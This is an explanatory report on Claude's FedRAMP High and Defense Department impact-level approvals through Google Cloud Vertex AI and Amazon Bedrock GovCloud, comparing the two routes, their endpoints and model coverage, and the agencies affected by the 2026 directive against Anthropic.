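# Claude on Google Cloud Vertex AI: FedRAMP High and Defense Department Authorizations

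## How the US government approves cloud services

Claude is a family of AI models from Anthropic. On April 2, 2025, Anthropic announced that US agencies could use Claude through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for running AI models, for work at FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Level 2. Both are levels of security approval for cloud services. Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which dates from 2011, the government assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. High is its strictest level. The Defense Department (which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) uses a separate scale of impact levels to sort cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Level 2 is the lowest.

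A cloud service can hold the highest FedRAMP authorization and the lowest Defense Department one because the two scales measure different things. A civilian agency and a military office may therefore have quite different permissions for the same service.

### From a data rating to an agency's decision

Before an agency considers a cloud service, it assesses what harm would follow if outsiders read its data, if someone altered the data, or if the data became unavailable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three ratings for each case in its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199). Low means limited harm to the agency's operations, its assets or people, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page reproduces examples of high impact, including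 major financial loss, loss of life, and an agency being unable to perform one of its primary functions. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. An ambulance dispatch system might rate high even if it holds few secrets, because an outage could kill someone.

The category determines which security controls the system needs. A control is one safeguard from a catalog that NIST maintains, such as logging out idle users or screening staff. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023), named for the catalog's fifth revision, lists 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. FedRAMP's current list for High (2026) has 409. The missing control required a plan of action and milestones, a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. FedRAMP dropped these schedules because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for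 a long time. A list of accepted weaknesses has replaced the schedules.

A provider that wants federal customers builds its service to the matching set of controls and hires a FedRAMP-recognized independent assessor to check it. If the provider applies at High, FedRAMP requires that the assessment be no more than three months old and that the provider itself have verified the rest of its paperwork within the previous seven days.

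The next step is the central approval. For years its best-known form was a provisional authorization from the Joint Authorization Board, since succeeded by the FedRAMP Board. "Provisional" means that an agency may rely on the approval when making its own decision, not that the approval is about to lapse. A provider can also find an agency to sponsor it. The sponsor first decides whether to use the service, then sends a signed letter to FedRAMP, which gives its own approval afterward. Other agencies make their decisions after FedRAMP's approval.

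The authorization to operate is the decision that permits an agency to use a cloud service. An agency official accepts the risk of running a particular system with particular data, and FedRAMP cannot do this on the agency's behalf. In a request for comment that closed in February 2026, FedRAMP described its approval as a sign that it "has packaged essential security information" for the agency to weigh. A service's FedRAMP level does not determine the security category of the system that an agency builds on it. Agencies regularly use the security information for systems with a lower or higher rating, and FedRAMP encourages them to. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the current rules, requires agencies to send FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter after they authorize a system.

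### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department follows the same two steps but uses its own scale and its own reviewing agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA writes the department's security requirements for cloud services and evaluates services against them, and its authorizing official grants and revokes the department's provisional authorizations. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* page, a provisional authorization saves time because an office in the department doesn't have to run a full approval process alone. The office still needs an authorization to operate from its own official.

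DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels. Much of the scale is based on controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The examples below for the two lower levels come from DISA's slides titled *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*.

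| Level | Data it admits | Example | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and unclassified information of low sensitivity that is not CUI | A public website | FedRAMP Moderate or High |
| IL4 | CUI, and other mission data, including data that directly supports military operations | A document with the marking "For Official Use Only" | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus Defense Department requirements |
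| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data of national security systems | Unclassified data in a system for commanding military forces | FedRAMP High, plus further Defense Department requirements |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | A military plan with a Secret classification | FedRAMP High, plus requirements for classified systems and separate infrastructure |

The department does no testing of its own at IL2. DISA accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High approval in full, a policy it calls reciprocity, and describes the result as "essentially an automatic" authorization. The provider needs no separate letter. HSToday's *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations* reports that Roger Greenwell, the agency's authorizing official, signed one blanket authorization so that offices would not have to wait for individual ones. The department's cloud catalog on the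 DoD Cyber Exchange website lists the entire FedRAMP Marketplace as a single IL2 entry, dated "Ongoing".

Any service with FedRAMP High authorization qualifies for IL2 automatically, subject to some conditions. The provider must meet the Defense Department's rules on personnel, the office that uses the service must accept the risk, and DISA can withdraw the automatic approval if the service becomes too risky. Listing IL2 alongside FedRAMP High therefore adds almost no information about how thoroughly anyone has examined the service.

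Anthropic tells public-sector customers that they can process CUI with Claude in a FedRAMP High environment. This is straightforward for a civilian agency with its own authorization to operate. A Defense Department office, however, cannot process CUI on a service authorized only up to IL2, because DISA excludes CUI from that level. The office needs at least IL4, regardless of the service's FedRAMP approval.

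On paper, IL4 requires little beyond FedRAMP High. DISA gives credit for the High controls, then checks general readiness and reviews the provider's policy on security clearances, adding further controls where the data or mission requires them. The provider must also find a part of the Defense Department to sponsor it, and DISA's official must approve the result. These steps can create a backlog. In July 2026, Google Cloud's compliance list (2026) showed about thirty services and features still waiting for DISA.

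### What an approval covers

Each approval applies to a particular service. DISA authorizes a specific cloud offering, not the company that sells it, and an application that runs on approved infrastructure still needs its own assessment. Google Cloud therefore tracks its status service by service and lists individual features that an approval excludes even when it covers the rest of the service. The authorization boundary is the usual term for the line between what an approval covers and what it excludes.

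An AI model is one of the things that can sit inside such a boundary. On its help page for public-sector customers, Anthropic takes up the question of whether its models themselves have FedRAMP authorization, and answers that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." The models run inside authorized environments, and the customer's compliance rests on the platform that hosts them. Strictly, then, nobody has approved Claude at FedRAMP High. Somebody has approved a service through which an agency can use Claude. (The same help page also uses the shorthand, and lists Claude on two cloud platforms as "FedRAMP-High".)

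The same model can be inside or outside an authorization boundary depending on how the customer reaches it. For instance, Anthropic warns that Claude Enterprise, its product for large organizations, has no FedRAMP authorization when a customer buys it through Amazon's online marketplace, although Amazon also runs Claude in a FedRAMP-authorized environment.

The assessor checks the service against FedRAMP's list for High, which has eighteen families of controls. They cover who can log in and with what privileges, which events the service logs, how it encrypts data in storage and in transit, how the provider screens its staff, and how it rehearses for and reports incidents. The list also requires penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Some controls apply to data centers, such as those on fire suppression and emergency lighting.

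No control on the list covers the accuracy of a model's answers, bias in them, or how the model behaves when a user gives it a bad instruction. The closest ones require providers to validate the information that enters a system, check software for tampering and have developers test their code. A provider could satisfy an assessor on all of these even if the model invents legal citations. An agency that wants to know whether Claude summarizes benefit claims correctly has to find out for itself, because a FedRAMP High approval provides no evidence about that.

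Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a provider sorts its significant changes by their effect on security. It must give 30 business days' notice before making "transformative" changes, but routine changes need no notice. Because the sorting depends on whether a change is likely to affect the system's security or privacy, a new model that answers quite differently but handles data in the same way does not necessarily count as a large change.

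### Why "authorization" became "certification"

The April 2025 announcement used terms that FedRAMP has since dropped. On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP changed "authorization" to "certification" in all its designations and replaced Low, Moderate and High with classes (FedRAMP, 2026). Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C and High became Class D. Class A is new and is for providers working toward a higher class. The new terms are part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single set of requirements that replaces a collection of guidance documents and FAQs.

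FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" because people were misreading the old term and acting on the mistake. In its request for comment, FedRAMP reported that providers often took its authorization as government-wide permission for any agency to start using a service immediately. Federal employees often believed they could use any authorized service without their own agency's oversight. Some security officials adopted services believing that FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing them, sometimes without reading the assessment. The new term is also closer to the statute, which, as FedRAMP points out, defines a "FedRAMP authorization" as a certification that a service has completed the process.

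FedRAMP dropped the label "High" for a related reason. Agencies must rate their own systems as low, moderate or high, and using the same words for a cloud service made it look as though someone had already done that rating. FedRAMP first proposed six numbered levels instead. According to the compliance firm InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP Public Notices Explained*, it settled on letters partly to avoid confusion with the Defense Department's numbered impact levels. DISA had also been trying to prevent that confusion, and its 2025 guide calls it inaccurate to describe a Defense Department authorization as a FedRAMP impact level.

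The new labels probably won't stop people from reading them as security ratings. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine tells its clients that the classes represent the level of security a service is to provide. When FedRAMP was considering numbered levels, it insisted that they indicated only the coverage and depth of the assessment material available to agencies, not the overall security of a service.

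The Consolidated Rules took effect on July 4, 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), they become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027. Besides introducing new names, they add a requirement that providers report on their security every quarter. The deadline for a first report of an incident, previously one hour in every case, now depends on the incident's severity and the service's class. It can be as short as 15 minutes at Class D, which FedRAMP associates with mission-critical services where a small incident could do catastrophic damage.

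FedRAMP will accept no new applications under its older process, known as Rev5, after June 11, 2027. Services that already hold a Rev5 approval keep it until at least December 31, 2028. The replacement for Rev5, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence and less on written plans. FedRAMP opened 20x to Classes A, B and C in August 2026. It had so far promised only a pilot for Class D, and in November FedRAMP (2026) announced changes to that phase of the program.

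## What was approved on Vertex AI, and for which models

Claude reached FedRAMP High on Vertex AI under an approval that Google already held. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* dates the company's High package, number FR1805751477, to December 4, 2019. The package went through the Joint Authorization Board, and Coalfire is its independent assessor. Under the 2026 names, it is Class D. Google adds to the package by submitting more services for review.

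Google Cloud added more than 100 services to its FedRAMP High authorization in May 2024. *Google Cloud Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization on 100+ Additional Services* (Palmer, 2024) lists the Vertex AI platform among them, along with tools for translation and speech recognition. Generative AI on Vertex AI, the service through which customers send prompts to large language models, became available to FedRAMP High and IL2 customers on March 14, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads release notes*.

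Google announced the new approval on March 20. *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High* (Gupta and Rison, 2025) described the service as a "secure enterprise platform for hosting the Gemini family of models", which are Google's own, and did not mention Claude. Its examples, a State Department chatbot for travelers and a search tool at the National Archives, both use Gemini.

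Thirteen days later, on April 2, Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) announced that Claude was authorized for FedRAMP High and IL2 work. Anthropic reported no separate assessment of Claude. It told agencies to access the models through Google's compliance tools.

FedRAMP approves services, not models, so Claude has no entry of its own in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public list of approved services. According to Google Cloud, a model can be used through an approved service only if the infrastructure that runs it meets FedRAMP's requirements, including continuous monitoring, the security checks that continue after approval. Google states that its own models and Anthropic's meet this condition, and that it is still setting up the monitoring for other models it hosts. Availability on Vertex AI alone therefore does not make a model usable at FedRAMP High.

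### What the April 2025 announcement covered

Under the approvals, civilian agencies could use Claude with sensitive unclassified data up to the FedRAMP High level, in fields such as healthcare, law enforcement, finance and emergency services. Defense agencies and contractors could use it only with unclassified information that is not CUI, because their approval went no higher than IL2. Anthropic described the approvals as groundwork for future use at IL5 but gave no date.

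Anthropic promised access to "the complete Claude model family" but named only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its most capable model. By September 2026, Google Cloud no longer listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among its available Claude models.

### How an agency sends a request

The agency first creates a folder in Assured Workloads, the Google Cloud feature that restricts a customer's projects to what a chosen compliance level allows. It selects FedRAMP High or IL2 and creates its project inside the folder. Customers must use the matching folder if they want Google's services to count toward their own FedRAMP High obligations.

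The restrictions depend on the level, and Google Cloud's *Data Boundary for Impact Level 4 (IL4)* describes those for IL4. At that level, the folder prevents the customer from creating resources outside US regions, limits which services the customer can run, and rejects outdated encryption protocols. Google sends support cases to US persons in the United States and charges 20 percent extra for the package.

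Next, an administrator enables Claude in Model Garden, the platform's catalog of more than 200 models, and gives the agency's application permission to call it. The application can then send a prompt to an endpoint, a web address that identifies the model and determines where the request goes. Google Cloud offers partner models such as Claude as a managed service, so Google's machines, not the agency's, process the prompt and return the answer. Google also handles billing and sets the terms for data handling.

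The choice of endpoint matters for compliance. Larbi and Nardini (2026), in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, describe three types:

- A global endpoint sends each request to any region with spare capacity. If a US region is full, the request might go to Belgium.
- A multi-region endpoint keeps requests within the United States or within the European Union.
- A regional endpoint keeps them in a single region.

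Since July 2020, FedRAMP has required services that handle high-impact data to keep it in the United States or in territories under US jurisdiction, so an agency with such data must avoid the global endpoint. However, *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Anthropic's general guide, recommends the global endpoint and uses it in the main code samples. An agency developer who copied a sample unchanged would send requests to a model that could run anywhere.

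Regional endpoints don't offer any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the US multi-region endpoint is the only way to keep requests to newer models in the US. Multi-region requests cost 10 percent more than global ones.

### What Google secures and what the agency must configure

Palmer explains that Assured Workloads runs in the same data centers as Google's public cloud and separates government customers by software, which Google calls a "Software Defined Community Cloud". Amazon's GovCloud, by contrast, consists of separate regions. Palmer argues that Google's design lets agencies pay commercial prices and get new features sooner. The drawback is that more of the protection depends on settings, many of which customers control.

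Google is responsible for the infrastructure that runs the models, and the agency is responsible for configuring its own environment. Google Cloud has written guides that match FedRAMP High controls to the settings of particular services, including Generative AI on Vertex AI. It shares the guides only under a non-disclosure agreement and doesn't apply the settings by default.

Google also recommends that agencies encrypt stored data with keys they control. This helps if the data ends up stored in the wrong place, but it protects a prompt less during processing because the model has to receive readable text. The agency therefore still has to control where processing happens.

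Gemini for Government, Google's AI application for agencies, depends on the same hosting service and most clearly shows how much configuration is needed. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* warns that several unapproved features remain available inside a compliant folder. An administrator may need to switch off the prompt gallery, answers that draw on Google Maps or Google Search, image and video generators, and the memory of earlier conversations. Some unapproved features can't be switched off, and Google advises training staff not to use them.

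A higher level can also mean losing a safeguard. Model Armor is a Google tool that protects against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the text it reads. FedRAMP High customers may use it, but IL4 customers have to turn it off because DISA had not finished reviewing it when Google checked the guidance in September 2026.

### The models available in late 2026

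That guidance, which Google Cloud reviewed on September 24, 2026, lists the application's built-in models by compliance level. Thirteen of the 21 models listed are Claude models. The oldest are from the 4.5 generation, and the newest are Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The list also includes Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Two months earlier, in the July 27 version of the guidance, Google Cloud named only its own models as meeting FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 requirements without extra configuration, and it left customers to ensure that third-party models complied. But Google's general FedRAMP guide already listed Anthropic's models as suitable for FedRAMP High that month. The September change therefore probably reflects Claude's addition as a built-in choice in Gemini for Government rather than a new FedRAMP approval.

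In November 2026, Anthropic listed 21 Claude models on Vertex AI, eight of which are missing from Google's compliance table. Four of the eight are older models that Anthropic marks as deprecated, meaning they are due to be retired. Three are versions of Claude Mythos, which has limited availability, and the last is Claude Fable 5.2, a later release. An agency can't infer the compliance status of these models from their availability on Vertex AI.

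The selection of models will keep changing, since Google decides when models leave the platform. In September 2026, Google Cloud promised to keep Claude Sonnet 5 until at least December 24, 2026, and Claude Opus 5 until at least January 24, 2027. An agency that builds a system around one model should expect to replace it and test the system again.

### Whether Claude on Vertex AI has IL4 or IL5 status

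Google and Anthropic give different impressions of how far Claude on Vertex AI has progressed beyond Impact Level 2 (IL2) authorization, which matters to any defense office that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI).

Google's statements concern the hosting service. According to its release notes, Google Cloud added Generative AI on Vertex AI to its IL4 and IL5 packages on September 29, 2025. That December, the Defense Department chose Gemini for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for three million personnel. Google Cloud (2025) described its commercial cloud as authorized at IL5. By April 2026, Google Cloud listed the hosting service as authorized at FedRAMP High and IL4, and it still did in September.

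In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for government* listed Claude on Vertex AI as available at FedRAMP High but not at IL5, and said that Vertex AI is not an IL5 environment. It gave no IL4 status for Vertex AI. It directed customers to Amazon Bedrock for work at IL4 or IL5.

| Statement | FedRAMP High | IL4 | IL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, release notes, on the hosting service | Supported since March 14, 2025 | Supported since September 29, 2025 | Supported since September 29, 2025 |
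| Google Cloud, guidance of September 2026, on the hosting service | Authorized | Authorized | No entry |
| Anthropic, November 2026, on Claude on Vertex AI | Included | No entry | Not included |

The features and models on a service can differ in status from the service itself. In July 2026, Google Cloud listed the function for tuning models on customers' data as still waiting for DISA at IL4 and IL5, but showed no such wait for the hosting service. To qualify as a compliant built-in model in Gemini for Government, a model must be generally available, have a US multi-region endpoint, and come with Google's commitment about where data stays. A model that runs only on the global endpoint would not qualify, even on a fully authorized service.

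This could explain why Google claims IL4 for the service while Anthropic claims no IL4 status for Claude there. It doesn't fully explain the disagreement about IL5, because Anthropic's denial covers Vertex AI itself, which by then had been in Google's IL5 package for more than a year. One company's statement may be out of date, or the two may mean different things by an IL5 environment. Or Google's package may support the service at IL5 while some other condition excludes Claude.

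IL2 is the only Defense Department level that Anthropic has announced for Claude on Vertex AI. It is unclear whether any particular Claude model there is cleared for IL4 or IL5. Google's table of built-in models doesn't resolve this, because a model can appear in it without supporting every level. The table has separate columns for FedRAMP High, for IL4 and IL5 together, and for the rules on arms exports and criminal justice data. An office that needs more than IL2 would have to get written confirmation for the exact model it plans to use.

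### The version that Anthropic runs

Since October 23, 2026, Google Cloud customers have also been able to use a version of Claude that Anthropic operates itself, which is almost certainly outside Google's FedRAMP boundary. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), which announced this version's general availability, describes the existing Google-run version as "in-boundary". Google Cloud's product page also advertises "in-boundary data processing" only for the Google-run version. This wording suggests that the Anthropic-run version is outside the FedRAMP boundary but doesn't prove it, since "in-boundary" could refer to Google Cloud's general security boundary rather than the one FedRAMP's assessor examined.

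Anthropic supplies better evidence. It tells agencies that the Claude API it runs itself has no FedRAMP authorization, and that they should use Bedrock or Vertex AI when they need one. It explicitly applies this to Claude Platform on AWS, the equivalent product for Amazon customers. AWS (2026) confirms that Anthropic operates that product and that customer data leaves the AWS security boundary. Anthropic doesn't name the Google equivalent, but the arrangement is similar, with Anthropic running the API and Google handling access and billing.

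According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the model in the Google equivalent still runs on Google Cloud's infrastructure. That counts in its favor, but the product would need its own FedRAMP assessment. Unless Google or Anthropic documents an approval, an agency should treat the Anthropic-run version as unauthorized.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Customers sign in to both with Google Cloud credentials and pay for both through Google. Python programs use a client called AnthropicVertex for the Google-run version and one called AnthropicGoogleCloud for the Anthropic-run version, but most of the remaining code is identical.

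Developers also have a reason to switch, because the Google-run version lacks several features of Anthropic's own platform, including file storage, code execution and managed agents. Anthropic advertises the full platform for the version it runs. A developer who wanted one of those features could move an agency's application out of the approved service by changing a few lines of code.

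## How the Amazon GovCloud approval differs

Amazon's approval for Claude came seven weeks after Google's and covered more sensitive defense work, but with older models. On May 23, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku had approval at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Agencies reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, in AWS GovCloud, two cloud regions for government and regulated customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) also covers two of Meta's Llama 3 models and several Bedrock features, including tools for building agents and for letting a model draw on an agency's own documents.

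Anthropic and AWS publicized the approval on June 11, during AWS's annual summit in Washington. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) said agencies could now build agents that process CUI, which defense offices could not do at the IL2 level announced for Vertex AI. In AWS's announcement, Anthropic's head of public sector said that Claude could assist defense agencies with "their most sensitive missions", which was an overstatement because IL5 excludes classified information.

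### The choice in mid-2025

In June 2025, the better platform depended on the agency and its data. A civilian agency did not need IL4 or IL5, and Google offered it the same FedRAMP level as Amazon with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A defense office with CUI needed Amazon's higher levels and had to use an older model. A defense office that handled only public information could use either platform.

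Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 was an older version of the model. AWS had offered an upgraded version in its Top Secret cloud since January, so some customers with Top Secret data had a newer Claude than defense offices with unclassified data.

The gap narrowed on July 10, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet became available in GovCloud, although Anthropic had already released Claude 4. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as approved at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5.

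### Approval model by model

Amazon's models were older because it announces approval for each model separately, even on a service that already has approval. Bedrock achieved FedRAMP High in GovCloud on August 1, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). Three months later, AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) announced that GovCloud customers could use the two models. The models received approval almost seven months later.

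Approving models individually appears to be Amazon's own practice and not a FedRAMP rule, since FedRAMP approves services. AWS doesn't identify in its notices who approves a model or what the review involves. In its GovCloud documentation, AWS directs customers to one list for the models available in each region and another for those with FedRAMP and IL4/5 approval.

AWS was still announcing approvals this way in June 2026. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval for those models. In a newsletter covering the same two weeks, AWS (2026) called them approved but called Claude Opus 4.8 only available.

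New Claude models now reach GovCloud much faster than they did in 2025. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (AWS News Feed, 2025) dates that model's general release to February 24, so GovCloud customers waited four and a half months for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined Bedrock in September 2025, according to *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (AWSInsider, 2025), and AWS (2025) announced it for GovCloud on November 10. In 2026 the wait fell to weeks and then to days at most, going by the approximate general release dates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in *What's New with AWS* (Joshi, 2026).

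| Claude model | General release on AWS | Release in GovCloud | Approval reported with GovCloud release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | Yes, at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 10, 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Second half of June 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 5 | Early July 2026 | By July 23, 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 | End of July 2026 | First half of August 2026 | No |
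| Fable 5.1 | Around September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | No |

The last column matters more to an agency than the release dates. In May 2026, *Amazon Bedrock models*, AWS's table of approvals, listed nine Claude models, none newer than the 4.5 generation. It appears to show FedRAMP High approval for four of them. Three are presumably the models that AWS announced in 2025, and the fourth is probably Sonnet 4.5. Two sources suggest Sonnet 4.5, though neither is an approval notice. It was the Claude model available in the GovCloud version of Kiro, AWS's coding tool, when Kiro received its own FedRAMP High and IL4/5 authorization in June 2026. *Supercharge regulated workloads with Claude Code and Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS article reposted under that title by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, also recommends Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud for work with FedRAMP High and IL4/5 requirements.

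There is even less evidence for the models after Sonnet 4.5. AWS's list of FedRAMP services, updated on November 11, 2026, treats generally available features of an approved service as in scope unless it specifically excludes them. A footnote adds that Bedrock's certification for serverless models, which run on machines that AWS manages, includes encryption, access controls, monitoring and the environment where the models run. The footnote doesn't specify which models qualify, and AWS maintains a separate list for that purpose, so only a generous reading would cover a new Claude model as soon as AWS adds it to Bedrock. An agency that wants to use Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 for high-impact data or CUI should get AWS to confirm the model's status in writing.

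### Whether Amazon was first

In June 2025, AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* called the company "the first cloud provider" to achieve FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 authorizations for Claude and Llama. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* attributed this claim to AWS and did not mention Google's earlier approval.

Amazon's claim to be first with Claude holds against Google only if it means FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 together. Anthropic had already announced Claude at FedRAMP High on Vertex AI on April 2, so Amazon was not first at that level. Amazon was ahead at IL4 and IL5, because Google didn't add its hosting service to those authorization packages until September 2025.

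Google's lead at FedRAMP High depends partly on whether a hosting service's approval counts as covering Claude. Amazon's service, Bedrock, reached that level seven months before Google's, and Claude was available on it in GovCloud by October 2024. If Amazon had counted Bedrock's approval that way, it could have claimed to be first at FedRAMP High too.

### Separate regions and export-controlled data

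GovCloud opened in 2011 and gained its second region in 2018. Its isolation depends less on the customer choosing the right settings than the isolation in Google's Assured Workloads does. AWS (2026) explained in July that requests to Claude Opus 4.8 can run in either region but stay within GovCloud's physically and logically isolated boundary.

Before an agency can use Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, an administrator must accept the model's license in a linked account on Amazon's ordinary commercial cloud, and a GovCloud administrator must then enable the model. An employee could mistakenly run high-impact data through the same model in the commercial account. According to AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, Amazon's ordinary US regions are certified only at Class C, formerly Moderate, which is too low for that data.

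The separate regions also help with data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that restrict exports of weapons and related technical information. Prompts and answers stay in GovCloud, but some descriptive data about custom models and reserved capacity may leave if the customer asks AWS to investigate a problem. AWS also prohibits customers from putting export-controlled data in the settings, file names or tags of a model evaluation job. A contractor could break that rule by naming a storage folder after a controlled missile component, even without uploading design files.

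According to AWS (2026), Anthropic classifies the newest model, Fable 5.1, as a Covered Model, so extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever customers use it. AWS and Anthropic have built safeguards that will let eligible customers use such models while keeping their data in a cloud environment the customers control. Until an agency has confirmed that it is eligible, it should ask where any retained prompts would go.

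### Claude in the Secret and Top Secret regions

GovCloud handles only unclassified data. Amazon runs other regions for classified work, and Claude reached the most restricted of them first. AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) dates Bedrock's launch in the Top Secret cloud to January 13, 2025, four months before the GovCloud approval, and describes the service there as having an authority to operate. At launch, the service lacked the tools for building agents and for connecting a model to an agency's documents, which AWS planned to add later.

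Bedrock became available in the Secret-East region ten months after the Top Secret launch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025), dated November 22, lists Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 among the first models there. Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic launched it in early June, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models*. AWS describes its Secret cloud as authorized for data up to Secret at IL6, and Bedrock appears at that level in *DoD CC SRG*, AWS's list of services with Defense Department approval.

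### The two routes compared

| | As of | Claude on Vertex AI | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval announced | 2025 | April 2 | May 23, then June 11 |
| Levels announced for Claude | 2025 | FedRAMP High, IL2 | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 in GovCloud |
| Levels listed for the hosting service | Late 2026 | FedRAMP High and IL4; sources conflict on IL5 | FedRAMP High (now Class D), IL4 and IL5 in GovCloud; IL6 in the Secret region |
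| Models at launch | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Anthropic promised the full family | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Current models | Late 2026 | Google's compliance table includes Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | GovCloud offers Fable 5.1; its approval status is unclear |
| Isolation | Late 2026 | Software controls within Google's public cloud | Separate GovCloud regions |
| ITAR data | Late 2026 | Google lists compliance for each model | Stays in GovCloud, except for some descriptive data |
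| Secret region | 2025 | None announced for Claude | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, from November |
| Top Secret region | 2025 | None announced for Claude | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from January |

### Four data sets

Each government office that wants to use Claude needs its own authorization to operate, whichever platform it chooses. Defense offices must also consider the Defense Department's 2026 supply chain risk designation, which can rule out uses that the security approvals allow.

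The first office has a collection of published regulations. Because the text is public, a civilian agency could use either Vertex AI or Bedrock. A defense office could too, since IL2 allows public information. Amazon's ordinary US regions would also be sufficient if the agency's system needs no more than FedRAMP Moderate.

The second is a civilian agency whose benefit files contain medical and financial details. It has rated its system as high impact, so it needs FedRAMP High but no Defense Department level. It can use either Vertex AI or Bedrock. On Vertex AI, the agency must keep requests in the United States and choose a model that Google lists at FedRAMP High. On Bedrock, it must use GovCloud and check that its chosen model is approved there. If it wants one of the newest Claude models, approval is easier to confirm in Google's documentation. Google also had the newer approved model in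 mid-2025.

The third is a defense program office whose engineering reports are CUI. Of the two routes, only Bedrock in GovCloud was open to the office in mid-2025, and in late 2026 Bedrock is still the only one with an announced approval for Claude at IL4 and IL5. The office would need Google's written confirmation before using Vertex AI. If the reports describe weapons, ITAR also applies.

The fourth office has a report classified Secret. It can't use Vertex AI or GovCloud for the report, and removing the names or classification markings wouldn't by itself make the report unclassified. The office needs Amazon's Secret region, where Claude has been available through Bedrock since November 2025.

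## Which agencies use Claude, and what limits defense use

Anthropic named no agency when it announced the Vertex AI approvals in April 2025, and both agencies in Google's announcement the month before were using Gemini. Most of the agency names made public since then come from a lawsuit. They show that Claude had spread through much of the federal government by early 2026, but not that any agency used it through Vertex AI. Agencies' AI use inventories or contract records might still identify an agency that did.

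### Agencies that had access to Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had refused to drop two restrictions on military use. Anthropic sued, and the agencies' responses to the directive became evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how 13 civilian agencies responded and rules on whether those responses were lawful.

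| Agency | Response in February and March 2026 | Product or route identified | Ruling in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use | USAi, GSA's AI platform | Unlawful |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | None | Unlawful |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use | None | Unlawful |
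| State Department | Told staff to cancel all work with Anthropic | A subcontract | Unlawful |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models within a week | None | Unlawful |
| Energy | Paused nuclear security work that used Claude | None | Unlawful |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model | None | Unlawful |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff | None | Unlawful |
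| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Announced that it would disable Claude | "Enterprise Claude" | No final action shown |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | Claude for Government | No final action shown |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to make Claude inaccessible | None | No final action shown |
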